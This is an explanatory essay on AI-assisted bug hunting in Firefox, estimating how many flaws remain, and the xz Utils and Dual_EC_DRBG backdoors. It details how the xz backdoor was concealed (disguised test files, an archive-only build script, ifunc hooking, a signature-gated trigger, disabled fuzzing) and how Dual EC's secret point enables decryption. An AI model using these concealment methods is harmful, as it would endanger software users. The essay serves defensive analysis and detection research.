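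One of the flaws was a 15-year-old bug in the code that draws a caption on a web form, and another was a 20-year-old bug in a component that transforms documents. Fuzzers had missed a third for years, although a tiny test page could trigger it. Firefox stored a measurement of a table in 16 bits, which can hold numbers up to 65,535, and a table with more rows than that could overflow it.

### A test case for every report

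In earlier experiments, Mozilla engineers asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and point out vulnerabilities. So many of the reports were wrong that the method was impractical on a large scale, since an engineer may need hours to refute a plausible report that a model can write in seconds.

In the 2026 system, the model tests its own hypotheses. Engineers assign it a file, tell it that the code there contains a bug, and ask for a test case. The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for instance that a certain sequence of events on a page frees an object that the browser still needs. It then writes a page that produces this sequence and opens it in a test version of Firefox with a sanitizer, which reports any misuse of memory. If the sanitizer reports no error, the model revises the page or the hypothesis and tries again. If it reports an error, the page is a witness, and an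 engineer can open it to reproduce the problem. Mozilla runs many such searches in parallel, removes duplicate findings and passes the rest to the developers.

When looking for flaws in the sandbox, the barrier that confines a website's code, the model may also rewrite the part of Firefox that runs inside the sandbox. This simulates an attacker who has taken over that part and is trying to escape. Mozilla reports that fuzzers have great difficulty finding such escapes.

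Requiring a witness removes most false reports, but also correct ones for which the model cannot build a working input. For accidental bugs, this means missing some real ones. For a backdoor that checks its trigger cryptographically, it could mean losing the only report that matters. A model might find in the code that a valid signature leads to a hidden command, but it could not build a working test case without such a signature, so the system would discard its report.

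The models can detect some problems that do not cause a crash. In one of Mozilla's published examples, a hijacked website process could send the browser's privileged main process any image to use as wallpaper. Decoding an image is harmless in itself. The model had to infer that the main process should not trust images from that source, because a flaw in the decoder would let an attacker escape the sandbox. But three group entries cover most of Mozilla's internal finds in Firefox 150, and Mozilla labelled all three as memory safety bugs, the kind a sanitizer detects.

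### "The defects are finite"

Mozilla announced the April results in *The zero-days are numbered*. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the program's maker knows about it. Mozilla ends the article by claiming that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find all of them.

The claim is based partly on a comparison with human researchers. Mozilla's engineers have years of experience with reports from the best of them, and had seen no category of vulnerability that people could find and Mythos Preview could not. The model also hadn't found anything that an elite researcher could not have found. The engineers expect future models to find more flaws of the same kinds, rather than new kinds that people can't understand, because people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether each part was correct.

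Mozilla also argues that making flaws easier to find shifts the balance towards defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of expert work looking for it. This works as long as skilled people can find flaws that machines miss. If machines find everything that people can find, defenders can find the flaws first.

A fixed program has a finite number of defects because its text is finite, but this doesn't establish how many there are or how anyone would know that the last one was gone. The comparison between models and human researchers covers only flaws that somebody has found, so it leaves out any that both have missed.

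The argument about attackers is stronger because it doesn't require a complete search. Defenders would only need to find the flaws that attackers would otherwise find. However, the argument assumes that attackers have to discover a flaw, and someone who planted a backdoor already knows where it is.

Mozilla cautions in a footnote that as AI does more of the programming, software might outgrow human understanding, and bugs could become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla therefore considers it essential that people can still understand critical software such as browsers. The author of a backdoor wants at least a few lines to be hard to understand, and can write them that way in an otherwise clear program.

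Firefox also keeps changing, so its developers add new flaws while old ones are being removed. Suppose the searches remove a fifth of the remaining flaws each month and developers add 20 new ones. The number of flaws then settles at 100, since a fifth of 100 is 20. Searching faster lowers this level but does not bring it to zero. Mozilla plans to scan each change as it enters the code, which would catch many new flaws before they reach users. In its May account of the method, Mozilla acknowledged that it had not yet found all the old ones.

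The same account contains better evidence of absence for one narrow class of attack. Researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit behaviour. Mozilla changed the browser so that nobody could alter these templates in the main process by default, instead of fixing each case separately. According to the logs, Mythos Preview later tried this route many times and failed. The design gives a reason why the attack should not work, and the failed attempts test that reason. This evidence is far weaker than a machine-checked proof like seL4's, but stronger than a failed search alone.

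### How Mozilla's counts changed

Mozilla's advisories list the flaws fixed in each new release under CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One entry can cover many bugs, so anyone who tests the claim by counting entries may undercount the flaws. *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150* (2026) has 43 entries covering 356 bugs. Mozilla grouped the memory errors that its own staff had found into three of those entries, which cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total.

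Mozilla later abandoned this practice. A note in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), from October 13, explains that every internally found memory error now gets its own entry. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts are an unreliable measure of security because companies don't have to assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover themselves.

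Mozilla still used group entries between April and July, so the advisories for Firefox 150 through 153 are roughly comparable. Most of the separate entries come from outside researchers.

| Version | Date | Separate entries | Of these, rated high | Group entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | April 21 | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| 151 | May 19 | 28 | 4 | 3 |
| 152 | June 16 | 37 | 11 | 3 |
| 153 | July 21 | 60 | 17 | 3 |

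The separate entries fell in May and then more than doubled by July. Outsiders evidently still had plenty to find after the Mythos search. But the rise does not show that Firefox was getting worse, because outsiders were also searching harder. Mozilla and other projects had already noticed a sharp increase in external reports in the spring.

On July 14, Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 152.0.6* (2026) rated two flaws critical, the highest level. Mozilla makes no technical distinction between critical and high. It uses critical for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be using, and someone had published code to exploit these two.

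Firefox 159, released on October 27, is the largest later release for which the full breakdown is known. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) counts 167 fixed vulnerabilities, 108 of them rated high, 52 moderate and 7 low. Counted bug by bug, that is down from 356 in Firefox 150. Comparing the 167 with the 43 entries for Firefox 150 would wrongly suggest that the number had almost quadrupled. But Firefox 150 came out four weeks after its predecessor, and OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) reports that Mozilla had since switched to a two-week release cycle. Leaving aside the small releases in between, that makes about 89 fixes a week in April and 84 in October.

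The share of flaws that Mozilla rated high severity had hardly changed either. It was 66% for Mythos Preview's April finds and 65% for all the flaws fixed in Firefox 159. These are different groups of bugs, and Mozilla bases a high rating on the type of memory error, without checking whether anyone could exploit the bug. Still, neither the number of flaws nor their severity had clearly fallen after six months of intensive searching.

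A steady number of fixes could mean that many flaws remain, or that people are searching harder for a shrinking number of them. Distinguishing the two would require running the same search, with the same model and budget, on successive versions of Firefox to see whether it finds fewer flaws each time.

### Another 81 in November

On November 5, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that it initially offered only to selected customers. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that the model helped find 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), Mozilla itself assigned the high-severity ratings. OpenAI also showed that 30 known issues were more serious than thought.

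According to Ben Asher and colleagues, the 14 high-severity flaws that Opus 4.6 found in February were almost a fifth as many as Mozilla had fixed in all of 2025, which puts the 2025 total at a little over 70. OpenAI therefore found more such flaws than Mozilla fixed in 2025, in a browser that Mozilla had been searching with AI since February. This comparison may somewhat overstate OpenAI's result, since the 2025 total would be too low if it counted each group entry as one flaw.

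The models had also become much better at turning flaws into attacks. In February, Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 several hundred times on the flaws it had found in Firefox, at a cost of about $4,000. It produced two attacks, which worked only in a test version without the sandbox. GPT-6 Cyber produced working attacks for 948 of the 1,724 vulnerabilities it reproduced in Linux. An earlier OpenAI model had produced 166 with the same set-up. Mozilla's policy of assuming, without checking, that every serious memory error is exploitable therefore looks sensible.

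On November 17, Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026) listed two more high-severity flaws that Mozilla had found itself.

### Old code and new code

If the later finds were all in code written after April, they would not show that the April search missed anything. Mozilla's advisories give some indication of the code's age, because Mozilla also maintains older versions for organisations that update slowly. In 2026, these included version 115, from July 2023, and version 140, from June 2025. When a group entry lists one of them, the flaws in that group were already in that version.

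The groups for Firefox 150 contain 316 bugs. The 55 in one group also affected version 115, so they were almost three years old or older. The 107 in another affected version 140 but are not listed for 115. The remaining 154 are listed for neither version. Many of these were probably less than a year old, but some may have been older, because Mozilla doesn't carry every fix back to its older versions. By this rough measure, about half of the 316 bugs were at least ten months old.

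Each of the next three releases also had a group entry that included version 115. So in May, June and July, people were still finding flaws in code that was already years old when Mozilla ran its April search. The advisories do not give the number of bugs in these groups.

It is also unclear whether the April search had covered those parts of the code. Mozilla directed the models to particular files and functions rather than scanning the whole browser evenly. But the JavaScript engine was the first place Anthropic searched in February, and new flaws kept turning up there. For Firefox 158 in October, Mozilla credited Amy Burnett of OpenAI with finding at least five high-severity flaws in the engine and its WebAssembly component, which runs compiled code from websites. Neither Mozilla's advisory nor the reports on GPT-6 Cyber give the age of the code involved, so OpenAI's 81 finds cannot be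 divided into flaws that earlier searches missed and flaws that developers added later.

### More than a thousand other projects

Anthropic applied the same approach to a much larger set of programs. By May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. About 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 further high or critical vulnerabilities in their own software.

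Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

The 90.6% indicates how reliable the model's reports of serious flaws are. It is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the thousand projects contain. If a program had a thousand bugs and a search correctly reported only one of them, the search would score 100% on this measure and miss 99.9% of the bugs.

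### The same flaw found twice

Two searches of the same program can supply some of the missing information if we know which flaws both found. A firmware case shows what this requires. EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use to build UEFI firmware, the software that runs first when a computer starts. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, December 1, 2026) describes a mistake from April 2008 in the code that lets a computer boot from a network. An attacker who reaches the machine while it is booting this way can send an oversized error message, overflow a block of memory and run code before the operating system loads.

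Google's security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a system based on its Gemini models. In a laboratory test, its engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which is meant to prevent this, was switched on. Anthropic found the same flaw in early September with an unreleased model given only the code. EDK II's developers made the flaw public on October 22 and rated it 9.5 out of 10.

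In January 2024, researchers disclosed nine other flaws in the same package of EDK II networking code, but the one from 2008 remained. The package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. Finding those nine flaws was good evidence that the code needed more scrutiny, not that it was now free of flaws.

### Estimating what both searches missed

That two companies found the same flaw suggests that capable models tend to find some of the same things. To estimate how many flaws remain in EDK II, one would need both companies' complete lists. Suppose one search of a program finds 100 bugs and another finds 80, with 40 in common. The second search found 40 of the first one's 100, so its detection rate is about 40%. If its 80 finds are 40% of all the bugs, there are 200. In general, with n₁ and n₂ for the two totals and m for the overlap,

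N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 100 × 80 / 40 = 200.

Together, the searches found 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 different bugs, which leaves 60. The bugs from the first search play the same role as planted flaws in fault seeding. Chance alone makes the result uncertain. The usual approximation gives a 95% range of about 166 to 234 total bugs, so between about 26 and 94 would remain.

That range is valid only if the two searches are independent, meaning that one search finding a bug does not change the chance that the other finds it. In practice, some bugs are easier for any search to find. Suppose a program has 60 easy bugs, of which each search finds 80%, and 1,040 hard ones, of which the first search finds 52 and the second finds 32. The first search then finds 48 + 52 = 100 bugs and the second finds 48 + 32 = 80. On average, they share about 38 easy bugs and one or two hard ones, or 40 in all. These figures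 are the same as before, so the formula again gives 60 remaining bugs, although 960 actually remain.

Language models probably have this problem to a considerable degree, since developers train them on much of the same code and published vulnerability reports. The formula can also overestimate the total. If one team searches only the JavaScript engine and another only the networking code, they will find almost no bugs in common, and the formula will give a huge total however few bugs there are. The result also depends on deciding when two reports describe the same bug, which is often a matter of judgment.

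The formula does not fit the Firefox series. Mozilla repaired the flaws between searches, so GPT-6 Cyber could not have found the 271 flaws from April in a current version of Firefox. A proper test would run the model on Firefox 149, the last version before the April repairs, and count how many of the 271 it found. The 30 known issues that OpenAI showed to be more serious cannot replace this test because it is unclear whether the model found them independently.

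Fisheries biologists can estimate a fish population from two successive catches that they remove. If two equal efforts each catch the same share of the fish still present, and the catches are c₁ and c₂, the original number was about c₁² / (c₁ − c₂). Catches of 100 and then 60 would imply 250 fish, with 90 left. Searches with Anthropic's two models found 14 and then 180 high-severity Firefox flaws, for which the formula gives a negative total. The method fails here because the second model was far better than the first and Mozilla put much more effort into using it. If the order had been reversed, the formula would have given a reassuring but equally unreliable estimate.

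Böhme studied a similar problem in fuzzing. His ecological approach treats new program paths as new species and uses an estimator developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a fuzzer has run n inputs, and f₁ paths have each turned up exactly once, the probability that the next input reveals a new path is about f₁/n. With a billion inputs and 20 such paths, the probability is about 1 in 50 million. Many paths that have turned up only once suggest that there are others the fuzzer has not yet reached.

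The estimator assumes that the fuzzer keeps generating inputs in the same way, but modern fuzzers learn from what they find, so their chance of reaching a given bug rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that, as a result, the simple estimators substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough may need a campaign many times longer to reduce the risk to that level. The paper provides corrections for a fuzzer that improves gradually, but no correction based on Opus 4.6's finds could have accounted for a jump to a model like Mythos Preview.

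Neither approach covers a function that someone built to escape the search. If the program in the first example also contained ten backdoors that neither search could find, the searches would still report 100 and 80 bugs with 40 in common. The formula would still give 200, although the true number would be 210, and it would give 200 however many such backdoors there were.

An adversary would need to know what the searches can find, which is somewhat harder when access to the model is restricted. Someone without access to GPT-6 Cyber cannot check in advance whether it would detect a backdoor disguised as an ordinary bug, so a clean result from it is stronger evidence than one from a tool anyone can run. But the adversary might be an approved customer or have a comparable model.

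## The xz Utils backdoor

An adversary does not have to test a backdoor against every search tool if no tool can produce its trigger. In early 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor of this kind into xz Utils, a set of free compression tools included in most Linux systems. On some of those systems, it let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in. A developer discovered it 33 days after its release because logins had become half a second slower.

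### Two years of useful work

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces Jia Tan's contributions from October 2021, when Jia Tan first wrote to the project and offered a small file of settings for text editors. At the time, Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils more or less alone and without pay. In spring 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began to complain on the mailing list about slow progress and to ask for a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Cox thinks the complainers were probably fakes. Jia Tan could change the project's code directly by the end of 2022 and published a first release in March 2023.

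Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, reconstructed the attacker's work from 1,020 code changes, 307 mailing-list messages and 2,944 GitHub events. Jia Tan mainly wrote code in 2022, then did most of the maintenance in 2023, including translations and the build and test systems. Much of this work was useful. An attacker willing to spend two years preparing will have the same record as an honest volunteer until the last step, so the record offered little protection.

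### Test files and a build script

A compression project needs unusual test files, some deliberately damaged, to check that the program handles bad input. Nobody can review such files by reading them. On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added several to the public repository, where developers can see every change. Two of them contained the backdoor's machine code, disguised. When Andres Freund announced his discovery in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he pointed out that no test in the next release, version 5.6.0, used these two files.

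An altered build script unpacked the test files. Build scripts adapt a program to the computer on which someone compiles it. Jia Tan put the altered script in the release archive, the package of source files that a maintainer prepares for each version and from which many Linux distributions compile their copies. The script was never in the repository, and the test files are harmless without it, as Collin explains in *xz backdoor* (2024).

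When a distribution compiled xz from the archive, the script extracted a second script from one test file. The second script extracted the compiled backdoor from the other file, and the build then linked it into liblzma, the project's compression library. This happened only when the build was producing a Debian or RPM package, the two common formats for Linux software, and only for one type of processor. Freund suspected the restriction to package builds was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

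The target was sshd, the OpenSSH program that lets people log in to a server remotely. OpenSSH does not use liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify sshd to notify systemd, which starts and stops services, that it is running. The library they add for this loaded liblzma, so the compression code ended up in sshd's memory.

The backdoor used a feature called ifunc, which lets a library choose between versions of a function when a program starts, for example a faster one for newer processors. The code that makes this choice runs before the system locks the table of function addresses. The backdoor changed one entry in that table so that sshd called the backdoor's code instead of a standard function for checking login keys. Reading all of OpenSSH's source code would not have revealed the backdoor.

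### A trigger that needs a private key

The backdoor ran only commands that carried the attacker's digital signature. The owner of a private key uses it to sign a particular message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The library contained only the public key.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, described the check a day after the disclosure, in a post that Patrakov (2024) copied to the mailing list where Freund had announced the backdoor. Someone who connects to sshd can present a certificate containing a public key of their own choice, which is essentially a very large number. The attacker would hide a command c and a signature σ in this number. The backdoor decrypted the number, checked the signature with the attacker's public key pk, and then followed a simple rule:

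if Verify(pk, c ‖ h, σ) = true, run c; otherwise, continue with the normal login.

Here h identifies the server, and ‖ joins the two items into one message. Because the signature covers h, someone who recorded a successful attack could not reuse it on another server.

A random number is even less likely to pass this check than to match the 64-bit trigger discussed earlier, and knowing the code hardly helps. An analyst who finds the secret string in the D-Link router can send it and watch the settings page open. In xz, the analyst finds only pk, which cannot be used for signing, and a constraint solver would not help either. Connections without a valid signature continue to the standard function, so a tester sees correct logins succeed, wrong ones fail, and nothing crash. Valsorda concluded that unless the backdoor had a bug, nobody could write a reliable network scanner for infected servers.

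This also means that only the attacker can produce a witness for the original library. Researchers have demonstrated the backdoor only in altered copies, after replacing the attacker's public key with one of their own. The code itself convinced everyone. An automatic tool could take a similar approach to the researchers by forcing a signature check to succeed and observing what the program does next, but it would need a way to identify suspicious checks. A login program also has legitimate signature checks, and forcing those to succeed would let strangers in too.

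### The change to the public fuzzing

Google's OSS-Fuzz service regularly fuzzed xz. In March 2023, Jia Tan redirected its bug reports to an address the attacker controlled. On July 7, Jia Tan switched off ifunc in the fuzzing builds, explaining that it did not work with the sanitizer that checks for memory errors.

Kokkonis and colleagues suggest that the change was meant to keep the backdoor out of fuzzing coverage reports, which show the lines that tests reached. Code behind a cryptographic check would appear as new code that no test ever reaches, and a developer might ask why. Cox is more cautious and writes that the change may have been innocuous on its own, although it also prepared for the later use of ifunc.

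Disabling ifunc in OSS-Fuzz probably mattered less than it seems. OSS-Fuzz compiled xz from the repository, which lacked the altered script, and the script would have done nothing outside a package build anyway. The fuzzers would therefore have tested a library without the backdoor even with ifunc enabled. But the new ifunc code had an ordinary bug, which apparently caused the crashes Gentoo Linux users saw on the day 5.6.0 came out. More fuzzing might have led people to examine that code sooner.

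### Half a second

Freund, who develops the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a pre-release version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. He had also seen odd errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He timed a failed login at 0.299 seconds without the backdoored library and 0.807 seconds with it. The backdoor spent the extra half second searching tables in memory for the function it was meant to replace. It had to finish this search before it could check any signature, so it delayed every login.

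The attacker had tried to suppress such side effects. The backdoor stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools, or signs that someone had started sshd by hand from a terminal. Freund at first saw no slowdown when he started sshd outside systemd.

The Valgrind errors had appeared on Red Hat's systems on March 4. On March 8, Jia Tan published a supposed fix that was unrelated to the cause. The next day, Jia Tan made the real fix by replacing the two test files, claiming to have regenerated them with a constant random seed so that others could reproduce them. Version 5.6.1, released the same day, contained the repaired backdoor. So people had seen one of the symptoms more than three weeks before the backdoor was discovered, but a trusted maintainer had explained it away.

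Side effects are useful evidence because they can appear without the trigger, but their size depends on how well the attacker writes the code. If the search had taken five milliseconds, the delay would have been indistinguishable from ordinary variation in login time. Otto Kekalainen, a Debian developer, believes that without the slowdown the backdoor would most likely have gone unnoticed for months or years (*Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, 2025). Nobody can calculate how often backdoors are caught this way, because those without noticeable side effects are much less likely to become known.

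### What open code contributed

Freund still found the backdoor within five weeks, when it had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions, such as Debian's testing branch and the beta of Fedora 40. He could trace a symptom in the login program to another project's compression library, and then to a script in that project's release archive, because all of these were public. His first announcement included a script, written by Vegard Nossum, that checked whether a computer's copy of the library was probably infected. If the product had been closed, a customer who noticed the delay could have done little except ask the maker, and in this case the person answering might have been the attacker.

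An unrelated change to systemd would also have closed this route before long. On February 29, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma automatically, to reduce its dependencies, and the project accepted the change on March 5. Removing an unnecessary dependency can disable a backdoor that nobody knows about.

Nobody found the backdoor by reading the code, although the test files were in the public repository for almost five weeks and anyone could download the archive that contained the script.

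### Comparing the archive with the repository

A distribution that compiled xz from the repository would not have received the backdoor, and Arch Linux switched to doing so on the day Freund reported his discovery. A distribution could also keep using release archives and check each one against the repository, but the two normally differ because maintainers add generated files so that users can compile the program without extra tools. Kekalainen found that the archive for xz 5.8.1, a clean later version, added a 26,434-line configuration script and dozens of other files.

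He concluded that a diligent Debian packager could not reasonably have spotted the backdoor. The altered script had the name of a standard file that often appears in such archives, and scripts of this type are hard to read even when harmless. He found only one small clue, a version number of 30 where the genuine file had 3.

Kekalainen considers it far too much work to compare every such file with its standard version. It is too much for a person, but a program could do it routinely, and the result would have been short. Julien Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, prints the comparison in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025). It has 28 added or changed lines, which a reviewer could at least have questioned.

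The attacker might have adapted to such a check. In a discussion among Debian developers, *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had used the repository, the script would have been there too. Another participant replied that problems are, in theory, more likely to come to light in the repository because more developers build and test from it. That seems right, but it only improves the odds of detection. The repository already contained the disguised machine code, and no one had raised an alarm about it.

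### Comparing two builds

A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source under the same conditions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Comparing these files can reveal that someone tampered with a program while compiling it. This does not help if the source archive is already compromised, as *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) points out, since everyone then reproduces the same backdoor.

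Malka proposes compiling xz twice, once from the archive and once from the repository, and comparing the results. If the two files are identical, they contain the same instructions and behave the same way for every input x in every state s, so a single comparison establishes a universal claim. But the claim is relative. The comparison shows only that the version built from the archive contains no backdoor that is missing from the version built from the repository, so someone still has to examine the repository.

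The two libraries were identical for a clean version of xz, and also for the backdoored version, because the script did not activate on NixOS. Malka then set a variable that made the script treat the build as an RPM package. The library from the archive grew to 258 kilobytes, while the one from the repository was 210, so they no longer matched. The earlier match was correct, because the NixOS library had no active backdoor. But it gave no assurance about the libraries that Debian or Fedora would compile from the same archive, so each distribution has to compare the files it ships.

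The method also requires reproducible builds. Malka tested 17 versions of the basic NixOS software collection from 2017 to 2023, and xz was reproducible in all of them, though 12 versions had one or two other packages that were not. The method assumes that the backdoored xz cannot interfere with the second build. Malka thinks such an attack would be extremely complex, but it is possible in principle.

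### Watching what the build opens

Another approach is to restrict what each step of a build may do. Compiling a library, for example, should not normally require its test data. *Build Code is Still Code* (Pappas and Gazzillo, 2026) presents Foreman, a 177-line program that records which files each step opens and compares them with a list of permissions. Pappas and Gazzillo forbade the compile step to open xz's test files and built the compromised version. Foreman issued two warnings, naming exactly the two files that contained the backdoor.

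Foreman does not rely on details of the signature or the login program, so it would also work for a very different payload hidden in the same place. However, the researchers chose their rule after learning how the attack worked. A rule that also covers the configuration step, which prepares the build, produces dozens of false alarms because that step opens test files for legitimate reasons. An attacker who knew the rule could store the payload in a file that the compile step has to open, such as a large table of numbers in the source code.

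### AI models and malicious updates

Some tests since 2025 have applied automatic tools to xz or to similar supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software from a trusted supplier. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) rates projects from 0 to 1 on several signs of risk. Scored in hindsight, xz received the maximum of 1.0 for how widely important Debian packages depend on it, and 0.64 for how easily a contributor could gain extra powers. Such scores can help decide which projects to audit, but they do not distinguish a backdoored library from an equally important and understaffed one without a backdoor.

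LILY, the fuzzing tool that compares successive versions of a program, was not tested on xz, but Kokkonis and colleagues did reproduce three older attacks with simpler triggers. LILY caught the 2021 attack on the PHP programming language in 16 of 20 ten-minute runs and the attack on vsFTPd in every run. For vsFTPd, it reduced 1,407 lines of differences to seven for a person to read. However, LILY must trigger a backdoor to detect it, so a signature check would defeat the tool.

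Language models can avoid this obstacle by reading the code instead of running it. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) compared the compiled library from xz 5.6.0 with the one from an earlier version, 5.4.7. A model summarised each of the 79 functions that differed and rated how sensitive the function's behaviour was, for example whether it opened network connections or changed system files. A model then read the summaries of the five highest-rated functions and judged whether the update was malicious.

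Functions from the backdoor were among the top five for both models tested. GPT-5 classified the update as malicious whether it was given its own summaries or those of the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini classified it as malicious when given GPT-5's summaries but as benign when given its own. One of GPT-5's summaries described a function as "atypical for liblzma", a remark that might have prompted a maintainer to look further. However, GPT-5 came out more than a year after the backdoor was discovered, so its training data may have included information about it. The test also used only one update, a malicious one, so it can't measure the false positive rate.

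The same researchers ran a larger test on 98 updates to six other programs. For each update, they made one clean version and three infected with ransomware, a remote-control program or software for attacking other servers. This gave them 392 versions in total. They did not use GPT-5 in this test because of its cost. In its best setting, GPT-5 mini detected 64% of the infected versions, and 98% of its alarms were correct. This means about 188 detections, 106 misses and four false alarms.

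The 98% figure depends on the test's mix of updates, three-quarters of which were infected. If one in 10,000 real updates were malicious, GPT-5 mini would, at the same error rates, raise about 390 false alarms for every 10,000 updates and have a 64% chance of catching the malicious one. Only about one alarm in 600 would be correct. A clean verdict would also be modest evidence, reducing the odds of malware to a little over a third of their previous level (0.36/0.96).

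Current models would probably do better, since GPT-5 mini was a small model even in 2025. But the malware in this test was easier to recognise than a carefully disguised backdoor, because the researchers had copied it into each program as a separate source file and did not disguise its functions as part of the program's normal work.

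## The Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC for short, is a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied and that NIST, the US standards institute, published in 2006. Most cryptographers believe it has a backdoor, although it contains no suspicious code like that in xz. People could recognise the xz backdoor once they had found it, because a compression library has no reason to check signatures during logins. If the suspicion about Dual EC is right, its backdoor is a number that somebody knows and that appears nowhere in the product.

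### What a random number generator does

Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper can't guess. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website each generate random numbers. They keep some secret to make keys and send others openly, for example to distinguish this connection from earlier ones. A computer can collect only a little real randomness from physical sources, so it uses a generator to stretch this into a long series of numbers. The generator keeps an internal number, its state, and at each step computes an output and a new state. As Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen explain in *Dual EC* (2015), nobody should be able to work out the state from the outputs. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output, including the secret ones.

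NIST's standard offered four generators. Dual EC was thousands of times slower than the others and was the only one that relied on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. The revised standard, NIST (2007), gives the coordinates of both. P is the curve's usual base point, but the document does not explain where Q came from.

### From one output to the next state

An elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation, in this case

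y² = x³ − 3x + b,

where all calculations keep only the remainder after division by a large prime number. A rule for adding two points gives a third point on the curve, and rP means P added to itself r times. A computer can quickly calculate rP from r and P, even if r has 256 bits. As far as is publicly known, nobody can feasibly work back from P and rP to r. Mathematicians call this the discrete logarithm problem.

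Write x(A) for the x-coordinate of a point A. When its state is r, Dual EC computes

output = x(rQ), without the top 16 of its 256 bits,

next state = x(rP).

Now suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP.

Multiplying the point behind the output by d gives the point behind the next state, so the eavesdropper doesn't need to find r. To see this with ordinary numbers, let Q = 7 and d = 3, so P = 21. If the state is 5, the output is 5 × 7 = 35 and the next state is 5 × 21 = 105. Someone who sees 35 and knows d can multiply them to get 105. Here anyone could find d by dividing 21 by 7, but finding d on the curve requires solving the discrete logarithm problem.

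The eavesdropper first tries all 2^16 = 65,536 values of the missing 16 bits. Putting each resulting x into the curve equation eliminates the half, approximately, that are not the x-coordinate of any point on the curve. For each remaining point A, the eavesdropper computes x(dA) as a candidate for the next state, runs the generator from there and compares the result with the real generator's next output. Two Microsoft cryptographers, Shumow and Ferguson, presented this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng* at a conference in August 2007. They tested it with their own Q, whose secret number they knew. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state.

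Such a d exists for any Q because the curve has a prime number of points. Whoever picks Q can easily learn d by choosing a secret number e, publishing Q = eP, and calculating d from e, while everyone else sees only P and Q.

The attack also works on real encryption software. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers put their own points into several libraries that implement TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. With 16 processors, they could break a connection in at most 2.4 seconds for one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library, about an hour for another, and up to three hours for Microsoft's library. An eavesdropper can record a connection and decrypt it years later.

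### A correct program with a backdoor

A program that implements Dual EC follows the published standard exactly. Unlike the D-Link router, it never compares an input with a secret string, and it has no hidden command. The eavesdropper sends it nothing and does the decisive calculation on another computer. In the notation used earlier, if B(x, s) means that the program departs from the standard, then ∀x ∀s ¬B(x, s) can be true while someone reads all the traffic. Even a machine-checked proof of this formula would not help, because it would show only that the program follows the specification.

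Someone who knows d could prove that the backdoor exists by publishing d, since anyone could then check that multiplying Q by d gives P. Examining the product cannot show that nobody knows d, because the code is correct and identical either way. A clean result therefore does not change the probability that a backdoor exists.

NIST's certification had the same limitation. In the 2007 standard, NIST describes validation as checking that a generator produces the expected results for given inputs. Products that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, also had to use the published points. A company that distrusted Q and generated its own would therefore have lost the certificate for Dual EC. Dozens of validated products eventually included the algorithm.

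The tests did not always catch ordinary mistakes either. Bernstein and colleagues report that a certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, always failed its self-test when configured to use Dual EC. Probably nobody had ever used it that way.

### Warnings before and after publication

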